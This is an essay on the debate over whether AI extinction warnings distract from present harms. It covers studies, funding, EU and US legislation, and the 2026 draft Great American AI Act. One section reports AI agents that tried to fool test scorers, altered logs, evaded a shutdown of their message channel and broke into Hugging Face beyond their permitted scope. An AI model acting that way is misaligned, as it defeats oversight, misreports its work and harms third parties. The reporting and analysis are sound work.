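The extinction headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. Only one rating of immediate harm fell, by 0.42 points in May. That drop was a little under 5% of the scale's range and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger June study found no drop. Its uncorrected P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, so a true fall of 0.42 is unlikely. In February the extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harm. The June respondents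 rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about deepfakes or lost jobs, but it is weaker evidence about attention, because a respondent can rate every danger a nine. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings, which force a choice, and asked people to sign a petition for responsible AI development, which shows whether they act on their concern. They asked about support for AI policies too, but their article bases its argument on the ratings. The experiments also tested only a single sitting, while the critics complain about years of coverage. Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" happening at the expense of present ones. No independent team seems to have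 repeated the experiments yet.

Some campaigners think extinction warnings are bad at getting the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilization. They think people avoid the thought of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't see how the story involves them. They say concern rises more when campaigners talk about harms close to home, such as losing a job. Ten months after they published this, Jacob Coxon's resignation post showed that an extinction warning can at least reach a very large audience for a while.

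### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Most people who make the charge do so in interviews and opinion pieces, where they rarely spell out how the distraction works. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from such sources. (Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which is a party to the dispute.) Their version goes like this:

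1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects: it increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, it helps companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and it leads politicians to propose laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

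Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each supposed effect of extinction talk exists, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. They think ChatGPT explains this better than the warnings do, and that it also explains why more people began to worry. They add that more investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. This seems right about 2023, though a critic could answer that most of the money went into building larger models and very little into checking them for bias.

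They point out that academics, politicians and civil society figures signed the 2023 statement alongside the executives, and that tobacco and energy executives gained influence over policy by playing down danger. Powerful companies can get access to lawmakers without warning of extinction. But a warning can change how lawmakers treat the person who gives it. When Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate in 2023, one senator asked whether he would be qualified to run it.

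Swoboda and colleagues have weaker evidence on framing. To show that companies worry about present harms, they cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in 2024 called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's image generator "unacceptable". Pichai was responding to a public embarrassment over a product. A company can apologize to customers for such faults and still prefer to talk to lawmakers about future harms. Their better argument is that frightening lawmakers is a risky way to avoid regulation, since frightened lawmakers may regulate more.

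People who doubt that extinction talk crowds out other legislation point to California. In 2024 its legislature passed both bills about present harms and SB 1047, a bill inspired by fears of catastrophic harm from the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, partly because it ignored smaller, specialized models that could be just as dangerous. Critics of extinction talk might have made the same objection. One state in one year is a small sample, but it counts against the idea that lawmakers have room for only one kind of AI bill.

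Swoboda and colleagues also reject premise 2, because they think attention isn't a fixed quantity. But they concede that extinction talk could cause "some" distraction. For example, removing bias and toxic text from training data is a priority for anyone worried about discrimination, but it may do little to prevent loss of control. Overall, they find the claims "largely unsupported".

Critics can best reply that their argument doesn't need the four effects. Richards, Agüera y Arcas, Lajoie and Sridhar, writing on the illusion of AI's existential risk, offer a simpler mechanism, that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. If so, talk of extinction could crowd out talk of discrimination without anyone investing more or any executive taking over a hearing. But the limit on attention doesn't determine which subject loses out. After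 a plane crash, newspapers usually run more stories about minor runway incidents, because editors have become interested in flying, and an unrelated subject gets less space. Whether attention to AI works the same way is an empirical question, and Swoboda and colleagues are right that the people making the charge have mostly not tried to answer it.

People who call extinction talk a "distraction" also assume that extinction deserves less attention than it gets. Price (2024), a philosopher, disputes that assumption in *Big bang, low bar*, his reply to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of AI doomsday. He argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the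 engineers whom Richard Feynman asked afterwards put the real figure at about one in 100. Price suggests the rate in commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from a technology that might kill everyone.

Price's principle establishes that somebody should be watching for extinction risks, but a critic could accept it and still think the subject gets too much of a legislature's time. Price thinks the polarization is unnecessary and wants the same community to work on both present harms and extinction risks.

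Branko Marcetic restated the charge during the September 2026 panic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here*. He grants that rogue agents deserve investigation, but thinks fixation on future superintelligence makes people forget what flawed systems are doing now. In one example, which CNN had reported, an American military analyst used a chatbot to write a report on a Chinese ship. The chatbot falsely claimed the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components, and US forces had aircraft in the air before officials found the source of the claim. One source said the episode "almost started a war".

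The example is hard to assign to either side, because it is a present harm caused by a weak system that people trusted too much, yet Marcetic points out that a war between the two countries could threaten our species. His article is also slight evidence against its own thesis, since he used the extinction debate to write about AI's other harms.

### Research effort and money

Roytburg and Miller describe the distraction argument but decline to judge it. The conference papers they collected, from 2020 to 2025, give some idea of where AI researchers put their effort. Of these, 2,959 used only the vocabulary of ethics, 2,874 used only that of safety, and 609 used both. Papers about extinction are probably a small part of the 2,874, because the safety label also covers jailbreaks, interpretability and testing, and only one of the eight groups of keywords concerns catastrophe.

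The network analysis found more separation between safety and ethics researchers than chance would produce. Of the possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected within five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% when the labels were randomly shuffled. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected at that distance, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers. Ethics researchers are loosely connected, and are about as far from one another as they are from safety researchers. This doesn't show that either field took people from the other. Ordinary AI research competes more with both, since the 6,442 papers came from a pool of 102,329.

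Researchers may talk about different subjects from the ones they publish on. At the NeurIPS conference in San Diego, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave a keynote titled "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?" When someone in the audience complained that everyone already knew about harms such as chatbot addiction, she answered that she didn't see those discussions. "I keep seeing people discuss mass unemployment versus human extinction," she said, according to Landymore's *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating*. At the same conference, Alex Reisner of The Atlantic noticed that Yoshua Bengio worried about future AI manipulating public opinion but didn't mention the fake videos that already do so.

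Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that they rarely discussed infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. These are the subjects that progressive critics care about most. The review doesn't show that existential risk researchers would have written about corporate power if they hadn't been writing about extinction.

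Work on extinction risk and work on present harms seem most likely to compete over money, and the funding imbalance is large. By 2023 Open Philanthropy alone had spent about 90 times DAIR's starting funds on AI safety research. Bristow and colleagues report that ethics researchers also complain of losing out in recruiting students and placing sympathetic people in influential jobs, and that some on the safety side dispute the imbalance. But the imbalance doesn't show that AI safety took money from work on present harms. Open Philanthropy's other large causes included global health and farm animal welfare, so money it withheld from AI safety would more probably have gone to malaria nets than to DAIR.

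Foundations that fund critics of AI companies kept funding them after extinction warnings became news. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, raising the yearly amount from about $330,000 to $550,000. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased systems, rose from about $114,000 a year to $443,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest. Foundations plan grants months ahead, so these figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding in 2023 but not a gradual shift away afterwards.

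### What reached lawmakers

If extinction talk had taken over the agenda, the reports of American state AI committees should show it, because state legislators were considering AI laws after the warnings of 2023 had become common knowledge. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analyzed the reports of all 18 state committees that had published one. Of these reports, 61% highlighted discrimination and toxic output as risks, and none dealt with AI that pursues its own goals.

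Talk of AI's benefits also competes with present harms for attention. Migineishvili and colleagues found that the committees stressed AI's benefits over its risks in every sector, and that their discussions of risk tended to be brief and vague. Federal policy moved in the same direction when the Trump administration dismantled President Biden's 2023 executive order, calling it a barrier to innovation. The order had covered bias and job losses as well as safety tests for powerful models, so dismantling it set back both people focused on present harms and those worried about extinction.

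Present harms also compete with one another for attention. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) examines what members of 33 parliaments say about AI and work. When they called for regulation, 36.1% of the discussion concerned copyright and the creative industries, and only 13.0% concerned management by algorithm, platform work and human oversight. The paper covers only speech about work, so it can't measure how much parliamentary time goes to extinction. Its figures suggest that warehouse workers supervised by algorithms compete for attention with other interests, some of them well organized, as well as with extinction warnings.

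The critics' strongest example is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, loss of control and similar dangers, and the other dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. The government said it didn't mean to minimize bias or misinformation, which it thought existing international processes and national governments could handle better. More than 100 organizations and individuals, including Amnesty International and Britain's Trades Union Congress, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They objected that it had marginalized the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that companies building the systems were helping to shape the rules.

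Swoboda and colleagues defend the summit's choice of subject by comparing it to climate summits, which concentrate on warming and leave habitat loss to others. That defense works only if someone else is dealing with AI's other harms. Britain had no AI law at the time, and the government planned for existing regulators to apply a set of principles without new legislation. But the summit didn't produce binding rules about extinction either. Leading companies agreed to let governments test their models, and Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to do it.

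The institute's later history gives the letter's signatories some support. Fears about frontier models had led to its creation, but in February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on freedom of speech or on bias, a central subject of AI ethics. But by then ministers were talking mainly about growth and national security, so extinction talk explains the institute's creation better than it explains this decision.

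### The EU's AI Act

Kayser-Bril makes a stronger claim about lawmakers in the same article as his tobacco comparison. He writes that until a few years ago "AI risks" meant "actual, proven risks" to policymakers, and cites American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 that he says never mention societal collapse. He adds that Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning in September 2023 and only a few months later pushed to water down much of the AI Act.

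He is right about the Commission's 2021 draft of the Act, which concerned uses such as hiring, credit and policing. His case is weaker for the United States. The White House's best-known report on AI from 2016, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, described machines that could escape human control and leave humanity extinct, and then advised that such long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy. The Commission's expert group had also argued over long-term risks before it finished its 2019 ethics guidelines. Officials had heard of the danger before 2023, but began to take it seriously that year.

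The timing doesn't fit his account of the Act well either, because the Act became stricter about both present harms and frontier models in the months when talk of extinction was most prominent. In the speech that alarmed him, von der Leyen also called the AI Act a blueprint for the world and asked for its quick adoption. Negotiators agreed on the text that December. It banned several practices that the 2021 draft had not, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and the indiscriminate scraping of facial images to build databases, and it added duties for the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

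Some governments and companies pressed to weaken the EU's AI Act, but they gave reasons other than extinction risk. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the large models on which others build products, and proposed codes of conduct instead. They wanted to protect Europe's chances of producing its own leading developers, such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. American companies had been lobbying to soften the Act since 2022, before the extinction statement was published.

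The Commission made its own large retreat in November 2025, more than two years after the speech, when it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission said it wanted simpler rules for business and that the technical standards weren't ready. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which von der Leyen had commissioned, had already blamed regulation for holding back the continent's technology firms. Concern about competitiveness explains the delay without assuming that extinction warnings played a part.

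Kayser-Bril could still answer that the Omnibus delayed protections for job applicants and people seeking loans but left the duties on developers of the most powerful models largely in place. The code of practice that explains those duties also changed as experts drafted it. Bareis and colleagues cite Yoshua Bengio's appointment as chair of one of its working groups as a sign that extinction talk shapes policy. Early drafts required every developer of such models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The final version, published in July 2025, lists discrimination only as a risk to consider and requires developers to assess four others: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

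This is the clearest case of displacement in the European record, although it concerns only one code and a handful of companies. The Act still covers discrimination by the systems that make decisions about people. The drafters' choice may reflect a belief that catastrophic dangers matter more in the largest models, or companies' preference for a shorter list. Either way, the code dropped the requirement that those companies check for discrimination and kept the requirement that they check for loss of control.

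## Whether the criticism requires AI to be weak

Many critics who call extinction warnings false argue that a language model recombines text it has already seen, so it can't understand anything, want anything or do much that its makers didn't put there. Events in 2026 make that view hard to defend, but only some of the criticism depended on it.

### The stochastic parrot

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors argued that readers supply whatever meaning a language model's output has. They treated fluency as a hazard because people are so used to fluent sentences coming from a mind that they assume one is there.

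Bender and the linguist Alexander Koller had set out the underlying argument in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering one islander in the other's place. It handles small talk well, but then the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, and the old messages don't help. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning.

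This thesis is about meaning, but people often use it to predict what AI will be able to do. In June 2026 a Salon interviewer summed up Cory Doctorow's book as telling readers to stop repeating lines such as "someday AI will be smarter than humans". Defector told readers in September that "Autocorrect will not be exterminating humanity". *Toward AI Realism*, published in the left-wing journal Spectre, criticizes such "AI debunkers", who see the technology as pure hype.

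The forecast doesn't follow from the thesis. Bender and Koller wrote about systems that learn from text alone, but developers now also train models by letting them attempt a task, such as writing a program, and reinforcing whatever worked. Bender could answer that a system can pass a test without knowing what a bear is. But a system can do damage without that knowledge if someone connects its output to tools, just as the octopus could flood a valley if its messages operated the gates of a dam.

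### Goals as descriptions

Richard Seymour's argument in Jacobin is about wanting, while Bender's is about meaning. Seymour argues that a model's "goal" is a description, not a cause. He accepts that researchers can usefully take the "intentional stance", the philosophers' term for predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. But he says any real purposes belong to the designers.

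In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry similarly distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures, which are constant drives tied to a sense of self and an impulse to survive, from the programmed goals of digital systems, which are narrow and depend on context. Boudry's example is a chatbot, which will sit idle forever if nobody uses it.

People who fear extinction mostly reply that none of this matters, because a chess program protects its king whether or not it wants anything. In their book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that whether such a program "wants" to win is "between you and your dictionary," meaning that it depends on how the word is defined.

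The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters*, which quotes that line, objects that wanting affects what we should predict. This seems right. A thing with standing desires would carry them from one job to the next and might act without being asked, whereas a mere pattern of behavior would end with the job. The dispute about goals is therefore partly about behavior, which people can observe.

Seymour's remark that a model has no active persistence over time is true of the model but less true of an agent. As Newport explains, an agent is an ordinary computer program that repeatedly sends a model a prompt describing its goal and current situation. The program keeps a record, so the system can pursue an objective for days even though the model never changes.

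Further goals don't require desires either. Suppose a machine can let its operators switch it off, or stay on and reach any one of three other outcomes. If we rank the four outcomes at random to represent its goal, being switched off comes first one time in four, and in the other three-quarters of cases the machine does better by staying on. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021. These results are limited because training doesn't choose goals at random, and because preferring to stay on in a small mathematical model is very different from seizing the world's resources.

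Good behavior now doesn't settle how later systems will behave either. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a model that mostly does what its makers want in training might stop doing so if it became more capable. He compares training with human evolution, which gave us a taste for sweetness because sugar holds energy, but we then invented sweeteners that hold none. Meek (2025), in *Computers that want things*, agrees with the critics that AI doesn't want anything but thinks this "is bound to change", because a machine that matched human abilities would need some form of motivation.

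### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their underlying ability. It intended the agents to work separately, but they found one another and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI published a report on 26 August, as did two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. The outside investigators had spent six days at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

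Many of the agents believed their tasks were impossible. They were often right, because OpenAI had set impossible tasks by mistake, about 200 by one security expert's count. So the agents looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. One left a message asking for help, others found it, and about 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that the agents shared tools and divided up work, and that a single agent issued about a tenth of the assignments. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that some worked out how to alter or delete the records of their actions.

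The investigators counted 688 agents in the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents took control of several of its servers. Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους* reports that many wrote in their messages that the attack was outside the scope of the test, and that nearly all of those took part anyway. Once inside, the agents searched for the answers to the tests that OpenAI had set them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on an unapproved message board.

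Seymour's reading, that the programs did what their setup had prepared them to do, is partly right. OpenAI had trained them to break into computers and then loosened their restrictions. But it hadn't told them to build a message board or attack another company, and it had told them not to go on the web. OpenAI wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". Treating a high score as the programs' goal would have predicted their behavior much better than expecting them to follow instructions. That goal is ascribed, in Seymour's sense, but it was still useful for predicting danger.

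Boudry's account is also only partly right. The agents had a narrow goal, since they wanted a test score and the published findings describe no plans for the world beyond it. But having a narrow goal didn't limit what they would do to reach it.

OpenAI found that agents had also cheated on tests that had nothing to do with hacking, including one involving a protein database. A METR report published in May had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from several companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* describes later disclosures, including attacks by Anthropic's agents on four companies and by Meta's agents on one.

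### What the tests showed

Models have also improved at work unrelated to hacking. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The figure was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which METR evaluated in March 2026. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too short. A 50% success rate is also far too low for most jobs.

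Claims about mathematics need more caution. In September OpenAI said that thousands of its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Internazionale summarizes Seymour's doubts: the agents built on results by two mathematicians, nobody had reviewed the work, and the institute offering a prize for the solution still listed the problem as open.

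More capable models are probably coming. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model released so far.

More than any of these results, the break-in contradicts the claims that language models can only repeat their training text and are too weak to do serious harm on their own. It doesn't settle whether models understand anything, and it doesn't answer the original paper's complaints about bias, energy use and misplaced trust. A model's ability to complete longer tasks also doesn't address Bender's main worries, which the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington reports are privacy, the environmental impact of data centers and chatbots' effects on people's mental health.

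### Negligence and loss of control

Critics have a good case for blaming the break-in on OpenAI's negligence. Agents began leaving notes for one another on an internal OpenAI service in May and had used it to reach the internet by the end of the month. OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it in early July, so it knew something was wrong before the attack. Within days the agents had a new message board. Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

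The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* calls superintelligence "the ultimate accountability sink", borrowing Dan Davies's phrase for an arrangement that lets people pass blame along until nobody is held responsible. Discussing what a machine might decide draws attention away from what its makers are choosing to do. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors made the same complaint about the 2023 pause letter. It is strongest in this case because OpenAI decided to loosen the safeguards, failed to check that the tasks were possible, and kept testing after an earlier breach.

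The same incident can involve both negligence and loss of control. When a badly maintained dam bursts, the owner is at fault, but the valley still floods. OpenAI tried to close the agents' channel and the agents opened another, which suggests that more care would have helped but might not have been enough. Other companies have reported similar incidents, which is worrying whether the cause is carelessness across the industry or systems that are hard to contain.

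The July break-in is good evidence that safeguards can fail, and some evidence that companies could build a system powerful enough to cause human extinction. It's very weak evidence that such a failure would kill everyone, because the agents weren't trying to hurt anyone and nobody died. Someone who thinks such a failure has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone can't put the overall risk above 0.1%, even if the break-in convinced them that safeguards are certain to fail.

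Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that the incident felt like more than halfway to a full AI takeover, and that later swarms might hide their actions better. She knows the evidence as well as anyone, but her impression depends on how much further AI would have to go to take over, which the skeptics dispute.

### Skeptics who expect AI to improve

Gary Marcus shows that a skeptic of extinction warnings can accept that AI will grow more capable. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), published two days after Jacob Coxon resigned, he says that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually, though he doesn't think they are trying to take over now or will be soon. But he argues that even a superintelligence with a motive would need a way to annihilate the entire species, and says he has never seen anyone who predicts this work out how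 with any sophistication. He says they picture a war between humans and machines without knowing how wars work.

Marcus also distrusts the companies as much as any progressive does. He thinks a decade of "Doomer" talk has made them richer and more powerful. He claims that each warning brings in billions more from investors, but the market evidence for this is mixed. Terra Daily reports that Marcus sat beside Sam Altman at a Senate hearing in 2023 and called for a national or international agency to govern AI.

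Blake Richards and his co-authors assume for the sake of argument that AI becomes superintelligent, then look for physical obstacles to human extinction. They point out that AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and raw materials. It could do without people only if mining, shipping, power plants and chip factories all ran themselves, and each step toward that would be a checkpoint at which people could notice the danger and intervene. Governments would also have to hand weapons over to machines, which would be another checkpoint.

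These checkpoints work only if someone is watching. OpenAI didn't discover its agents' attack on its own, although a fully automated economy would be much harder to miss than a message board. Richards and colleagues also expect a superintelligence to see that it needs us and so preserve us. That reasoning assumes that the machine cares about its own survival, which Boudry denies, so skeptics can't easily use both arguments. A machine that didn't care about its survival might destroy the people who keep it running without losing anything it valued.

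Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the most developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. They argue that useful products lag well behind laboratory progress, and adoption lags behind products, because organizations and laws change slowly and people are cautious where mistakes can kill. They also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world. In their view, a very capable system need not have much power unless people give it some, and people can limit what it may do with methods already used for other software, such as monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs.

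Their answer to the paper clip story follows from this. A machine would have to prove itself in smaller jobs before anyone let it run a factory, and one that took its instructions so literally would fail long before it controlled anything important.

The break-in is awkward for this view because it happened before adoption, when there were no cautious customers to limit what the agents could do. Only the company testing the agents stood between them and Hugging Face, and it had deliberately switched off some of the protections. The agents acquired power that nobody had granted them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the attack relied on ordinary weaknesses, including login details that someone had left exposed online, and that better security is the normal remedy. I would add AI companies to their list of places where mistakes can kill, but the rest of their argument about slow adoption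 still holds.

Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher, also doubts that AI will cause extinction, but he doesn't accept the premise that AI is becoming more capable. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025), he calls the evidence that AI is heading toward general intelligence "flimsy" and thinks that many apparent improvements are changes in presentation that make users trust the product more. The 2026 results are strong evidence against the claim about presentation. His best point, which doesn't depend on that claim, is that people in AI policy will happily discuss laws to stop a future AI from controlling society but regard it as too political to discuss how AI companies might do so.

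### What distrust of the companies needs

The criticisms of AI companies differ widely in what they assume about the technology:

| Criticism | What it requires of AI |
|---|---|
| Extinction is impossible because models only recombine text | Weak at nearly everything, and likely to stay so |
| Companies oversell their products, and people rely on them where they fail | Weak at the job in question |
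| Companies write, check and rewrite their own safety rules | Nothing |
| Companies take people's data and mistreat data workers | Nothing |
| AI concentrates wealth and power in its owners' hands | Strong enough to be worth owning |
| Companies run tests that they can't contain | Strong enough to get out |

Only the criticism in the first row faces a serious problem. The second still holds because AI's abilities are uneven. A model that can break into a server may still invent the cargo of a Chinese ship, as in the incident Branko Marcetic described, and stronger models may make the problem worse by giving people more reason to trust them. Marcetic's argument in Jacobin against using AI in war and health care therefore depends on AI being unreliable at those jobs, and it would weaken if AI became reliable.

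The third and fourth rows concern how the companies behave. Heidy Khlaaf's objection that a company shouldn't set its own level of tolerable risk applies equally to a relief valve, a hiring program and a superintelligence. An illustrator whose work was used as training data has the same complaint whether the model's images are good or bad.

The criticism in the fifth row becomes more serious as the technology improves. Blix and Glimmer see the problem as whom AI is useful to, and cite people whose visas the US government revoked after AI tools flagged what they had said. Butterick, a programmer and lawyer who found his own work in the training data, argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI will gradually corrode liberal democracy "if AI works as intended", by amplifying the concentration of capital. His argument doesn't depend on malfunctions or malicious users, and he assumes that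 AI will make most people materially better off in the near term.

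## Which regulation this view supports and which it opposes

Critics who distrust AI companies and doubt the extinction warnings want laws that companies can't rewrite and that cover the AI systems people already encounter at work, at the bank and in the hospital. They support state AI laws, civil-rights and labor protections, limits on data centers, and lawsuits against developers. They oppose federal bills that would cancel state laws, and they are suspicious of bills that regulate only the largest models. In 2026 they mostly objected to proposals in Congress to cancel state laws in exchange for rules on the largest models, rather than to the rules themselves.

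### From distrust to binding rules

The reasoning that leads from distrust to policy goes roughly like this:

1. Companies abandon costly promises when nobody outside can stop them, so the rules have to be laws.
2. Companies choose their own tests and publish the results they like, so someone else has to do the testing, with a legal right to see the records.
3. Industry can capture a single regulator, and a friendly government can starve it, so several bodies should be able to enforce the law, including state attorneys general and the courts.
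4. Lawmakers have limited time, so they should start where AI does the most harm.

People who fear extinction can accept every step of this argument and still disagree with the critics about where AI does the most harm, or soon will. Suppose an agency has enough staff to examine either five frontier developers or the software that screens 40 million job applicants a year. Examining the software would save 1% of the applicants, or 400,000 people, from a wrongful rejection. Examining the developers would cut the yearly chance of a disaster that kills ten million people by one in 10,000, saving an average of 1,000 lives a year. With these invented numbers, many people would start with the developers. If the cut were only one in 100 million, it would save an average of one life every ten years, and the job applicants would come first. A critic can reach that conclusion without thinking the chance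 of catastrophe is zero.

People who doubt the extinction warnings still have reasons to regulate the largest AI developers first. These developers are among the most powerful companies in the world, and that power is the AI Now Institute's main concern. In April 2023, before the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, Timnit Gebru, Alex Hanna, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West joined in a policy brief urging the EU to bring general-purpose models under its AI Act. Their argument, which doesn't depend on what future models might do, was that developers make choices about data and design that a hospital or employer can't undo after buying the product.

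They also suspect that rules written only for frontier models leave everyday systems unregulated. Such rules usually apply above a threshold of computing power or revenue, and training a program to rank job applicants takes a tiny fraction of the computing power that a frontier model needs. Lawmakers could then claim to have regulated AI without regulating the software that rejects job applicants. This objection is weak when legislatures remain free to pass other AI laws, as California's did in 2024, but much stronger when the frontier law also stops states from passing them.

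### The draft Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a proposal of that kind, a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It combined federal rules for the largest developers with preemption, meaning that a federal law cancels or blocks state laws on the same matter.

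The federal rules were fairly strict. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), they would cover developers of the most powerful models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies would have to publish a safety plan and, every six months, hire licensed auditors with full access to their records, staff and systems. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, but Anthropic took in about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so the maximum fine for one continuing violation would be a little over 1% of its revenue.

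The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying more than $1 billion in property. Someone who dismisses the risk of human extinction from AI can accept that definition, since it covers disasters the size of a plane crash. But the harm had to come from a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack, or an AI system acting without meaningful human oversight, so the definition would not cover a lender's model that rejected a million qualified Black applicants.

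In return, for three years states would lose the power to regulate how companies develop AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. The draft also left general privacy, consumer-protection and civil-rights statutes in place, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan's office named two California laws that the draft would affect. One makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and the other concerns watermarks on AI-made content. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors had asked for both kinds of law in their 2023 reply to the pause letter.

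The campaign group Demand Progress organized a letter opposing the draft, and more than 130 groups signed it on 18 June. The signers included the AI Now Institute, the research institute Data & Society, Public Citizen, several large unions, parents' groups, and the Alliance for Secure AI, an AI safety group. DAIR did not sign. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), the signers supported some provisions, including stronger federal standard-setting and transparency from the largest developers. They wanted Congress to pass these without "a federal ban on state regulation of AI", which they called the heart of the proposal.

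The groups mainly argued that developing a model can't be separated from deploying it. If a state forbids a chatbot to explain how to build a bioweapon, they reasoned, the company can comply only by training the model differently, so its lawyers will say that the state is regulating development. But companies also put filters around finished models, as Anthropic does for chemical and biological weapons, and a state could require filters. The groups made a better point about lawsuits. Preemption can block enforcement even if companies never win in court, because an attorney general with a small budget may not bring a case if the richest companies in the world can spend years arguing about whether a law regulates development or deployment.

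The signers cited the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to show that the real safety work happens in training. AI Now's researchers say that documents of this kind empty "safety" of its meaning. The two positions are consistent, because a company can describe its training accurately and still make worthless promises. The signers also warned that AI was improving the tools for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. AI Now was therefore willing to sign a warning about mass-casualty weapons, provided that the warning concerned existing systems.

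### How the safety groups answered

Several safety groups opposed the draft in nearly the same terms as unions did. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said that state lawmakers had been "a backstop for tech accountability" while Congress stalled, and that tying their hands "would be a generational mistake". Liz Shuler, president of the union federation AFL-CIO, rejected "any attempt to tie the hands of states". MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes both. The ACLU objected that the draft could block anything from antidiscrimination requirements to AI safety laws.

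These groups agreed because preemption threatened both kinds of law. States had passed nearly all of the country's protections against discriminatory software and deepfakes, and all of its frontier safety laws, which were in California, New York and Illinois. A critic who wanted a stronger hiring law and a safety advocate who wanted a stronger frontier law would both have to wait three years or persuade Congress, which had so far passed neither kind.

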